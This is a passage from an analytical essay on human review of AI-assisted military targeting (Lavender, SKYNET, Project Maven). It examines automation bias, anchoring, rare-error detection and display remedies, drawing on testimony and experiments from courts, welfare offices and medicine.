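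The staff who checked the sample may also have relied on the same intelligence as the program. If a file wrongly listed a man as a member, both the program and the checker could have repeated the mistake. A flag that was correct when checked also became wrong if the target later gave away his phone. According to a legal analysis published by the Lieber Institute, thousands of people may have been misidentified. The reported figures support that claim but not a more exact number, and they don't show how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

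### Automation bias, misreading or policy

B.'s account of his own checks sounds like a typical case of automation bias. His unit looked for mistakes at first, but relied on the system more as it kept "getting it right". He also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This trust may have been reasonable, since grieving soldiers might make worse decisions than a program.

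But the officers said they knew about the 10% error rate, so they did not necessarily overestimate the system. By their account, the organisation accepted the errors in advance. One said the protocol was to go ahead even when an officer didn't know whether the machine was right in a particular case, because it was "statistically" fine.

There is stronger evidence that the scale of the attacks was deliberate policy. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* drew on military orders that the newspaper verified with officers. Israel greatly expanded the set of targets, let officers endanger more civilians in each attack and removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians at risk. It fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks.

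Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, goes further and argues that AI supplied the means for a mass killing that Israeli leaders had intended from the start. He cites a published account of a cabinet meeting held about 48 hours into the war. When the army's chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why there weren't 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets, and Netanyahu told him to bomb with everything he had. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

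*Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, a reply to the Times published by The Cipher Brief, objects that the limits on civilian deaths were not quotas that every attack had to fill. A limit also does not determine whether a particular attack was proportionate. This is a fair legal point about individual strikes, but it does not settle whether commanders chose to accept weaker evidence to get more targets.

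The testimony fits a deliberate policy better than a mistake by individual reviewers, though misreading at higher levels may have contributed. The Post reported that senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, and a former official doubted that the people who wrote the reports always knew. A commander could therefore mistake a Lavender score for an analyst's conclusion. Commanders may also have assumed that the 90% figure still held after they lowered the threshold. If so, they misread the figure and relied too much on the system, even if every reviewer below them followed orders.

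Several kinds of records would help to separate these explanations:

- Written orders could establish whether the male check was official policy or a shortcut that some units took. If an order told officers to check nothing else, blaming their trust in the machine would make little sense.
- Approval logs could be matched with scores. A reviewer who uses judgment should reject more people at 60 than at 95. If approvals stayed near 100% as the threshold fell, the scores were deciding who became a target.
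- Logs could also show whether reviewers opened the intelligence behind a flag. The Post reported that an analyst could see it with a double click. An officer who had the time and authority to do this, but didn't, could be showing automation bias.
- Training material and interviews could show what reviewers thought the score and the 90% meant. An officer who believed that nine in ten targets were fighters, when the check had covered affiliation, misunderstood the figure.

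The Israeli military has published none of these records. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims, including +972's, without access to the systems. But it finds that the available evidence suggests speed was a higher priority than accuracy.

The later film "NAZA", whose title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, draws on testimony from 24 anonymous members of the Israeli military and intelligence services, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The directors describe the killing of civilians as "a calculated and intentional act" in Abraham and Szor (2026), *‘NAZA’*. The additional witnesses make the earlier accounts harder to dismiss as the complaints of a few officers. But Abraham also wrote the +972 report, and the film uses earlier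 reporting, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

### SKYNET, an early case

The question of what a high score means also applies to SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program from about 2012 that analysed the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan to look for al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept published slides about it in 2015 that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked.

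The NSA had only seven known couriers for the program to learn from. The program was a random forest, the kind that Airwars describes in Christo's story, and it looked for people whose travel and calling patterns resembled the couriers'. One of its highest scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militants, and a journalist who visits militants can easily have phone records that look like a courier's.

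According to the slides, the best version of the program wrongly flagged 0.008% of people when it was set to miss half the couriers. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 4,400 people in a population of 55 million. Even if Pakistan had 1,000 such couriers and the program found 500 of them, only about 10% of its flags would be correct. The NSA's estimate of the error rate was also unreliable because the agency had so few couriers on which to test the program.

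Nobody has shown that the United States killed anyone because of a SKYNET score. The slides describe how the program worked and how the NSA tested it. For Lavender, the public has testimony about its use but no comparable technical documents.

### Project Maven and the vehicle at Barisha

Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme, began in 2017 by training image-recognition algorithms on drone footage to detect vehicles, people and other objects. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests. Palantir took over and supplied the Maven Smart System.

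Published performance figures mainly cover speed and military equipment. Kahn and colleagues report that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's algorithms, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Newer versions may do much better. The figures leave out false alarms, so a commander could not use them to work out how often a "tank" on the screen was a tank, let alone whether a person belonged to an armed group.

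The 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi at Barisha, in Syria, shows how a correct detection can end in a disputed killing. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, describes the case of Barakat, who was going home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound, about 300 metres away. Maven detected the men's vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm.

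Maven's role became public only in 2026, through a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians, and the Pentagon has not released the results of a second review.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which prevented an omission error. Somebody then had to decide whether the men inside were a threat. If the commander treated the detection as evidence of hostility, that was interpretation bias. But the commander may have understood the detection correctly and judged a vehicle near the raid to be dangerous for other reasons. In that case, a human observer's report could have led to the same attack. It is unclear from the public account which happened. Without Maven, however, the US forces might never have noticed the three men.

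### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven also reached Somalia in December 2017, at an air base that housed US special forces. Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, described the war there to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Shabibi compared harm to civilians before and after Maven's arrival and found that it rose, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the version of his analysis in The Intercept, contrasts this finding with advocates' claims that the technology makes targeting more accurate.

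The comparison cannot show that Maven caused the rise, because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes there. US Africa Command then reported 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If one strike in seven had harmed civilians throughout, the number of harmful strikes would have grown from five in 2017 to nine in 2019 without any effect from Maven.

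Dividing the harm by the number of strikes would remove that problem but would not correct for the looser rules. A commander who is allowed to attack on weaker evidence will probably kill more civilians per strike, with or without AI. Better investigation could also raise the count. As journalists and human rights groups paid more attention to Somalia, they were likely to find deaths that nobody would have recorded earlier.

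A fairer test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules. The military has kept the data needed for this classified, including how many strikes the algorithms assisted. Comparing Somalia with Iraq and Syria would not help much, because Maven arrived in all three countries in the same month.

The finding is more useful as an answer to the advocates. If Maven had greatly reduced civilian harm, one might expect some sign of it in the figures, but Shabibi found none. The looser rules could still have hidden a modest benefit. Maven may also have added to the rise by finding more things to attack, as it did at Barisha.

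### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

A US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in 2024. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* reports that a joint investigation by The Independent and Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of an airstrike for which officials had acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. The Barisha attack was earlier, but Maven's part in it became known through Manson's book.

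An acknowledgement that AI assisted a strike does not establish what the AI did. The software could have correctly marked a military object near al-Rawi, in which case his death would raise questions about proportionality and whether anyone had noticed him. It could also have mistaken something civilian for a target. Nothing in Marijan's account suggests that a classifier had flagged al-Rawi himself as a member of an armed group, so his case differs from those of the men on Lavender's lists. Marijan proposes that armed forces document the decisions of operators, commanders and legal advisers in a form that allows independent review. Investigators could then trace which output contributed to a death and what the person who reviewed that output did with it.

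### Why testimony and experiments seem to disagree

Each kind of field evidence is missing something different. The SKYNET slides show how an agency designed and tested a classifier, but not what happened to the people it flagged. The six officers who described Lavender can report orders and habits that no outsider could observe, but they are too few to establish how common those habits were. They also disagree about timing. One told +972 that the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two, while others dated the approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war and its widest use to some weeks later.

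Officers may also have reasons to emphasise the machine's part. B. said the machine "did it coldly", which made the work easier. This resembles the moral buffer Cummings describes, and an officer who felt that relief at the time may still emphasise the machine's part when describing the work later. But several sources admitted making serious decisions themselves. One said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

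Lavender's reviewers said they had to treat a flag almost as an order, so they could have distrusted the program and still approved its targets. Some evidently did distrust it, since they criticised its accuracy to +972. Their testimony therefore need not contradict experiments such as the one in which Israeli personnel, who were free to refuse a strike, preferred intelligence from human officers to intelligence from an AI.

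The participants in the experiment knew the source of their intelligence, but according to the Post, the reports to senior Israeli commanders did not identify it. Commanders could not show an aversion to AI if nobody told them that a recommendation came from AI. Omitting the source could also remove a useful caution, because a commander who knew that a file began with a resemblance score might ask for another source.

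Experience may explain some of the difference too. B.'s unit reduced its checks after seeing the system succeed repeatedly, whereas participants in the simulated targeting studies made at most about a dozen decisions. Someone who distrusts a program at first may rely on it heavily after a thousand flags that seemed correct. In Gaza, reviewers would seldom have learned that a flag was wrong, because the attack that followed could kill the people who might have told them.

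## Whether required human review adds biases of its own

Human review can do harm, even if a weak check looks useless at worst. Listening for a male voice on a flagged person's phone, for example, can remove some wrong flags from a list but can't add a civilian to it. More generally, reviewers can reject correct flags, reject wrong ones more often for some groups than for others, or add people the software had passed over. Their presence may also lead commanders and developers to use the software less carefully. Most of the evidence comes from courts, welfare offices and hospitals, where researchers can often find out afterwards which decisions were right.

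### What a review removes and what it adds

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 people as members of an armed group, and 100 of the flags are incorrect. Without review, the army acts on all 100. A careful reviewer who rejects 60% of the incorrect flags and 10% of the correct ones approves 40 incorrect flags and discards 90 correct ones. A hurried reviewer who rejects 20% of the incorrect flags and 2% of the correct ones approves 80 incorrect flags and discards 18 correct ones.

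The classifier created the false flags that the reviewers approved, and the review failed to remove them. The discarded true flags are errors that the review created, because the classifier had been right about those people. Both reviewers still lower the share of false flags on the list, from 10% before review to 8.3% after the hurried review and 4.7% after the careful one. The careful reviewer discards 90 correct flags to remove 60 wrong ones, which is worthwhile for anyone who thinks killing a civilian is more than one and a half times as bad as leaving a fighter alone.

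This calculation compares the reviewer with a machine acting alone. The reviewer could also be compared with an analyst working without the machine, who might never have suspected most of those 100 people. People can do worse with a machine's advice than without it but still better than the machine alone, so a study's result depends on which comparison the researchers made.

### Reviewers who improved the result

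Some of the best field evidence for human review comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected abuse and neglect use a risk score to help decide which cases to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with those the software should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

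The staff were handling real cases, and no experimenter had planted these errors. The staff had also heard from the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had information that did not depend on the score. An analyst who sees only the data behind a flag lacks such independent information.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments on many tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse when the AI was better. Whether review improves targeting therefore depends partly on whether analysts recognise members of an armed group better than the classifier does, and an army can't measure that without knowing who the members are.

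The largest recent field study is from medicine. Using the records of more than 460,000 women in German breast cancer screening, Eisemann and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not. The AI evidently helped the radiologists, but the study can't show that the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group of women was screened by AI alone. Radiologists also learn from biopsies whether a suspicious shadow was cancer, whereas targeting analysts rarely find out whether they were right.

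People can also make a machine's results worse. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) asked 554 Americans online to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again if a court released them. Each judged 25 real defendants whom courts had released, so the researchers knew the outcomes. Among defendants who attended trial and were not arrested again, people working without a risk score wrongly rated 17.7% as likely to miss trial or be rearrested. People who saw the score wrongly rated 14.8% that way, but the score alone would have been wrong about only 10.1%.

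Participants were poor at judging when to trust the score. Those who were more confident in their own predictions did worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases. The ten who said they simply followed the score did better on average than those who combined it with their own judgment.

This result applies only partly to the review of flags. Participants could raise a defendant's risk above the software's score and so create false alarms that the software had not. A reviewer who sees only flagged people can't do that, but an officer who also puts forward names can. One Israeli officer said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system.

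### Seeing the machine's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one is given. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested it in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* by giving 150 people in Spain three mock criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. About half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and the others judged it afterwards.

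In the third case, 66.2% of participants who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong rating. When those who judged first then saw the rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right answer. This was not significantly different from the 34.2% who were right at the same step among those who saw the rating first.

Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the machine's wrong answer outright. Judging from the figures, another 67 chose "medium", which counted as an error because the statements clearly pointed one way. In a review of flags, that kind of doubt could be harmless or even useful as long as the reviewer can send the file back for more work, but a reviewer who has to approve or reject on the spot doesn't have that option.

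In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues gave 260 Spanish speakers nine cases and asked them to rate the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's rating gave an average of 18, and people who had seen it gave 28. When the statements pointed to guilt but the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. The wrong ratings therefore shifted the average answer by about ten points, but people still leaned towards the right verdict on average. Correct ratings made no significant difference here, though they had helped in the smaller experiment.

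A ten-point shift matters little when the evidence is clear, but evidence that someone belongs to an armed group is often unclear, and ten points could then decide whether a reviewer approves a flag. Anchoring could also be stronger in military work, because an analyst often sees the flag before opening the file, whereas all the participants had read the witness statements before they saw the AI's rating. However, the participants were members of the public with no training in weighing evidence, so trained analysts may be less susceptible.

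These participants still did better than the machine alone, which was wrong in every case that tested them, but the anchor made them do worse than people judging alone. In targeting, this means anchoring mostly weakens a review and doesn't add wrong flags to the list.

Officials at work defer to algorithms much more than participants in experiments do. In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that staff disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The 18% covers only the high ratings, so it can't be used to work out how many ratings staff should have changed overall. The system does not show staff this figure, and someone else must approve any change to a rating, so disagreeing takes more work than agreeing.

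Judges in Kentucky did nearly the opposite. In 2011 the state required them to consult a risk score before making pretrial release decisions. The score recommended release without a payment for 90% of defendants. According to the research that Green and Chen cite, the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back. In both places an official had to consider a score and make the final decision, so the requirement alone isn't enough to predict how much the official will rely on the machine.

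Even an accurate score can distort a decision by drawing attention to the one thing it measures. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that many public decisions must balance reducing risk against other aims, so better predictions do not necessarily produce better decisions. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS summary of a talk on their bail and lending experiments, reports that participants became more averse to risk when they saw the scores. A membership score, which rates how closely a man resembles known fighters, could affect a targeting decision in the same way. The screen may not show how many children live in his building or whether soldiers could arrest him instead.

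### Advice that fits a stereotype

A review can add a bias that the classifier doesn't have if reviewers accept some flags more readily than others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, made by either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They did not favour the algorithm's predictions, so there was no sign of automation bias. In the second study, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority with a negative stereotype.

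They did this whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert, so the bias came from the reviewers. The bias did not appear in a third study, of 1,345 Dutch civil servants, which took place shortly after a scandal in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families, many of them from minorities, of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If they are right, selective acceptance of advice is real but can change. An army at war is unlikely to offer similar conditions, because its reviewers hear every day about attacks by one particular group.

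Green and Chen found a related pattern in the bail experiment. They left race out of the score's calculation but included it in the profiles participants read. When the score was higher than the estimate people gave without it, participants moved 68% of the way towards the score for Black defendants and 54% of the way for white ones. They went above the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white ones.

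Race did not fully explain this. Participants tended to go above the score for defendants with more previous arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. The score already took these into account, so participants counted them twice. Seeing the score still reduced false alarms by about the same proportion for both groups.

A reviewer can treat groups very differently without the totals showing it. Suppose 50 of the 100 false flags in the earlier example are on migrant workers and 50 are on people born in the town. A reviewer who rejects 40% of the false flags on migrants and 80% of those on townspeople approves 30 on migrants and 10 on townspeople. The total of 40 matches the careful reviewer's, but a migrant with a false flag is three times as likely to become a target as a townsperson with one.

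Human review can also reduce such differences. In Allegheny County, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the share of cases sent for investigation, and that the staff's decisions reduced it to 9%. These were experienced workers making real decisions, so they are arguably better evidence about professionals than the bail experiment's online volunteers. But they also spoke to people who knew the families, while an analyst may know a flagged man only through data.

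Police work is closer to targeting, since officers also look for suspects. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these could correct many faulty recommendations, but they would mostly catch mistakes they wouldn't have made themselves. If an officer and the software both tend to suspect young men from the same district, the officer will approve the software's flags on those men.

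### Rare mistakes and fading skill

Reviewers of a reliable classifier may approve hundreds of correct flags before a wrong one appears. The best experimental evidence on how well people detect rare events comes from visual search. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a laboratory version of luggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

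The comparison with luggage is imperfect. A tool is visible in the image to anyone who looks long enough, but a file may contain no sign that a flag is wrong. In the earlier example, one flag in ten is false, which makes false flags far more common than tools were in the experiment's rarest condition. The effect would matter more with a classifier that made so few mistakes that its reviewers had almost forgotten it could be wrong. A review that misses a rare false flag catches fewer errors than its designers expected, but it doesn't add one, since the army would have acted on the flag without a review.

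Users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and ask for permission along the way, report something similar. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people confirm so many requests that they stop paying close attention. The paper draws on other researchers' work and developers' accounts, not on a new experiment. Developers who supervise coding agents often treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests. A targeting analyst could similarly start to treat a high score as a sign that the rest of the file is in order.

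Long use of a machine may also weaken the skills a reviewer needs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. A reliable system gives its operators little practice, but they have to take over in the cases it can't handle.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported field evidence from four Polish centres where experienced doctors had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. The patients or the workload may have changed in the meantime, so the AI was not necessarily the cause. If it was, the harm goes beyond weak supervision of the AI, because the doctors became worse at working without it. Military analysts who had spent a year approving flags could similarly become worse at building a file on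 someone from scratch.

### Two checks on the same evidence

The staff in Allegheny County could notice a wrong score because it conflicted with something they had learned elsewhere. A reviewer who sees only the evidence that produced a flag is unlikely to find such a conflict. If a man scores seven because he often calls known members, his call log will show those calls. Reading the log confirms that the software counted them correctly, but doesn't reveal why he made them.

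Such a reviewer can even become more certain for no good reason. In the territory where 2% of adults are members, a flag from the better classifier is right 65% of the time, or odds of 90 to 49. Suppose frequent calls to known members are ten times as common among members as among other residents. A reviewer who treats a flagged man's calls as fresh evidence multiplies the odds by ten, to 900 to 49, and concludes that he is 95% likely to be a member. If the classifier has already taken full account of the calls, the likelihood is still 65%. Participants in the bail experiment made the same mistake when they raised their estimate of a defendant's risk because of arrests already included in the score.

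Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems to, because both reviewers can miss the same errors. If each catches 60% of the 100 false flags, and their misses are unrelated, the first leaves 40 and the second reduces these to 16. But if nothing in the files on 40 people shows that the flags are wrong, both reviewers can catch only the same 60. The other 40 false flags would remain even if the army required more reviewers.

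The second reviewer may also see that a colleague has already approved the flag. That approval is another anchor and a reason to spend less time on the file. If the second reviewer catches only one in ten of the false flags the first let through, 36 remain instead of 16. Similarly, on the *Vincennes*, the air defence adviser passed on reports of a descent without checking his own console.

Hiding the flag from a second reviewer would keep it from anchoring their judgment, but might not remove biases they had already learned from working with the machine. Healthcare in Europe's *To err is human, to forgive, divine* describes three experiments in which Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute found that people adopt an AI's systematic errors. Volunteers worked on a simulated medical diagnosis with an AI that was wrong about a certain type of case, and they kept making the same kind of error after the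 AI's help ended. An analyst who has spent months approving flags on men who change phones often might therefore suspect the next such man without seeing any score.

A more independent check needs a different source of information as well as a different person. Someone who knows the man could say whether he takes orders from the armed group, and the classifier's phone records would not influence the answer. Even this check can fail if the informant's earlier reports put the man on the list used to train the classifier.

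Reviewers also can't see patterns of error in a single file. A reviewer who approves a false flag on a migrant worker can't tell that 30 of the 40 people wrongly approved that month were migrants. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes the review of single outputs as they appear from "systemic" oversight, in which other people examine results over days or weeks and can change the system or how staff use it. In targeting, this second group would need to find out independently whether some of the approved people were members, because a signature on each approval shows only that someone reviewed the file.

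### When a review becomes a reason to flag more people

The most serious argument against required review is that it can make people other than the reviewer less careful. Ben Green, who ran the bail experiment with Chen, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms because everyone believes a person will catch the mistakes. For the same reason, developers may accept a higher error rate and commanders may accept a lower threshold.

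In the earlier example, suppose commanders know that analysts will review every flag, so they lower the threshold and accept 2,000 flags instead of 1,000. The extra flags are weaker, and 300 of the 2,000 are false.

| List and review | False flags approved | True flags approved | Share of approved flags that are false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 flags, no review | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 1,000 flags, careful review | 40 | 810 | 4.7% |
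| 1,000 flags, hurried review | 80 | 882 | 8.3% |
| 2,000 flags, careful review | 120 | 1,530 | 7.3% |
| 2,000 flags, hurried review | 240 | 1,666 | 12.6% |

The hurried reviewer now approves 240 false flags, more than twice the 100 the army would have acted on with the shorter list and no review. Even the careful reviewer approves 120. With the hurried reviewer, who misses 80% of false flags, more people are wrongly targeted if the review leads commanders to accept a list with more than 125 false flags instead of 100, because 80% of 125 is 100. For the careful reviewer, who misses 40%, the limit is 250.

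The hurried reviewer also approves 1,666 true flags from the longer list, compared with 900 on the shorter list without review. Some would consider that gain worth 140 more wrong attacks, but a commander who trusts the review to prevent those attacks may not realise that choosing the longer list means accepting them.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that review causes the longer list. Green analysed policies and studies of oversight, and did not measure what developers or commanders do when they expect a review. Commanders may lower a threshold for other reasons. In +972's account of Lavender, officers did so because their superiors demanded more targets, which could have happened without any reviewers. The Israeli military responded to that account by citing its rule that analysts verify each target independently. Green's argument concerns this kind of reassurance, though an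 army that enforced such a rule could fairly cite it.

An experiment could test the idea by having officers choose a threshold for a classifier after seeing how many false flags each setting produces. The researchers would tell half of the officers that analysts will review every flag. If that half chose lower thresholds than the others, the researchers could then measure how many of the extra false flags real analysts catch.

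### Blame without control

Review also affects who is held responsible for a mistake. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame the nearest human operator when a complex automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over it. In Elish's comparison, the operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the system and of those who built and manage it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

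Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators used instead led them to think there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the failure but kept the reactor running.

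Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that an explanation which stops with them leaves out the people who designed the control room and neglected the maintenance. The same could happen to an analyst who approves a mistaken flag. The log would contain the analyst's name and the time of the approval, but perhaps not who decided what the screen would show. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control when it gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so.

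Military cases don't fit the idea perfectly. After the *Vincennes* shootdown and the Kabul strike, the people at the consoles did not end up taking the blame, and the greater danger may be that nobody does. If an AI system had been involved, the analyst could have blamed the system's score, the developer could have blamed the analyst, and the commander could have blamed both.

There is also a good argument for keeping a person responsible. Unlike software, a human reviewer can refuse an order that seems wrong and can later answer questions from a court or an inquiry about what they knew. Having to justify a decision can also reduce errors, as it did in the flight simulation. But for this to work, the reviewer needs enough time and information to reach a different answer, and must be able to reject a flag without being punished. Otherwise the army can still question the reviewer, even though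 the reviewer made no real decision.

In Christo's case, the analyst is the easiest person to blame, but other people set the time limit, chose the threshold and left the shift without a translator. Investigators would have to question them too, and ask whether they had relied on the analyst to catch their mistakes.

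## Tests of ways to reduce misreading and over-reliance

An army that wants its reviewers to catch more wrong flags can change what the screen shows, the order of their work or the time they have for it. A drop in wrong approvals does not prove that such a change has improved their judgment. If a stern warning leads reviewers to approve 60% of both right and wrong flags instead of 80%, they will approve fewer civilians as targets but be no better at telling civilians from fighters.

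Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that help distinguish calibrated reliance from reluctance to accept advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the machine's answer when it is right and their own first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the machine is wrong. Someone who accepts less advice will keep more right answers but also more wrong ones, so self-reliance rises while AI reliance falls. Of the 22 studies in their review, 20 tested novices, so the results may not apply to trained analysts.

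### Saying what a score measures

The simplest remedy for Ben's mistake is to replace the label "member" with a sentence such as "his records resemble those of known members, but nobody has confirmed that he is one". Ben would then know what he still had to check.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes a related experiment in which Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people to select job candidates using an AI dashboard. People who saw one overall matching score checked less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, although their decisions were no worse. Separate scores for calls, movements and contacts might likewise encourage an analyst to check each one. But the experiment did not test whether people understood the scores.

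Users may also ignore a written explanation. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars because their controls might not prevent drivers from misusing the automatic steering. It sent a software update with more prominent alerts and an optional written summary, but no training. Kahn and colleagues report that the instructions were easy to ignore and recommend that users meet qualification standards for understanding a system. An army could require reviewers to explain what a seven means before they work on real files.

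Researchers could test the wording by giving two equal groups of analysts the same files, with the label "member" for one group and the longer sentence for the other. Some files would contain an innocent explanation for the high score, and others would contain strong evidence of membership. If the longer sentence reduced approvals equally for both kinds of file, it would only have made the flag sound weaker. A long explanation can also make people trust an aid too much. In Dzindolet's experiments, people trusted an aid more after learning why it might make mistakes.

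### Showing how often flags are right

People easily misjudge precision when they have to work it out from percentages. In 1998, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. The doctors reasoned correctly in 10% of cases when given percentages, and in 46% when given the same information as numbers of people. A targeting screen could spare reviewers the calculation by stating that about 16 of every 100 people flagged in this territory are members.

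Military experiments suggest that such a statement could help reviewers rely on the list as a whole to the right degree, though they still wouldn't know which 84 of the 100 people are not members. People relied on a combat identification aid more appropriately when they knew its reliability, and the Israeli image analysts became stricter when they knew that an aid was poor. But knowing the aid's precision did not clearly improve the analysts' ability to tell targets from other objects.

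A classifier's precision can fall sharply when an army uses it in another territory, so the screen would also need to show where and when the army measured the figure, or that nobody has measured it locally.

Confidence levels for each case have had disappointing results so far, although they seem more useful because they could direct attention to the doubtful flags. In a simulated task of managing uninhabited vehicles, labelling the software as "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not improve people's use of its advice, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. Raees and Papangelis also list displays of an AI's uncertainty among the remedies that had no effect.

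### Explanations and the evidence behind a flag

Ana could have opened the call log but didn't. If the screen had shown her which calls raised Christo's score, she might have noticed that they all went to one person. Such explanations are among the most popular remedies, but they can make people accept wrong advice as well as right advice.

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, mostly outside the military. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. In one of the studies, 92 radiologists read mammograms with AI advice, some of them with heatmaps highlighting suspicious areas. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps tended to lead radiologists to diagnose disease that was not there, probably because they concentrated on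 the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. The overall differences between groups were not significant.

More explanation does not reliably reduce misreading or over-reliance. In a study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, very simple explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong, while in an experiment on personnel selection, complex explanations overloaded people. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

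*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers contrary evidence. It argues that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In experiments with 731 people who solved mazes, explanations could reduce over-reliance, particularly when the maze was hard and the explanation easy to use. Anyone can check a marked route through a maze by seeing whether it crosses a wall, but a list of the phone calls behind a score is much harder to check because it doesn't give the reasons for the calls.

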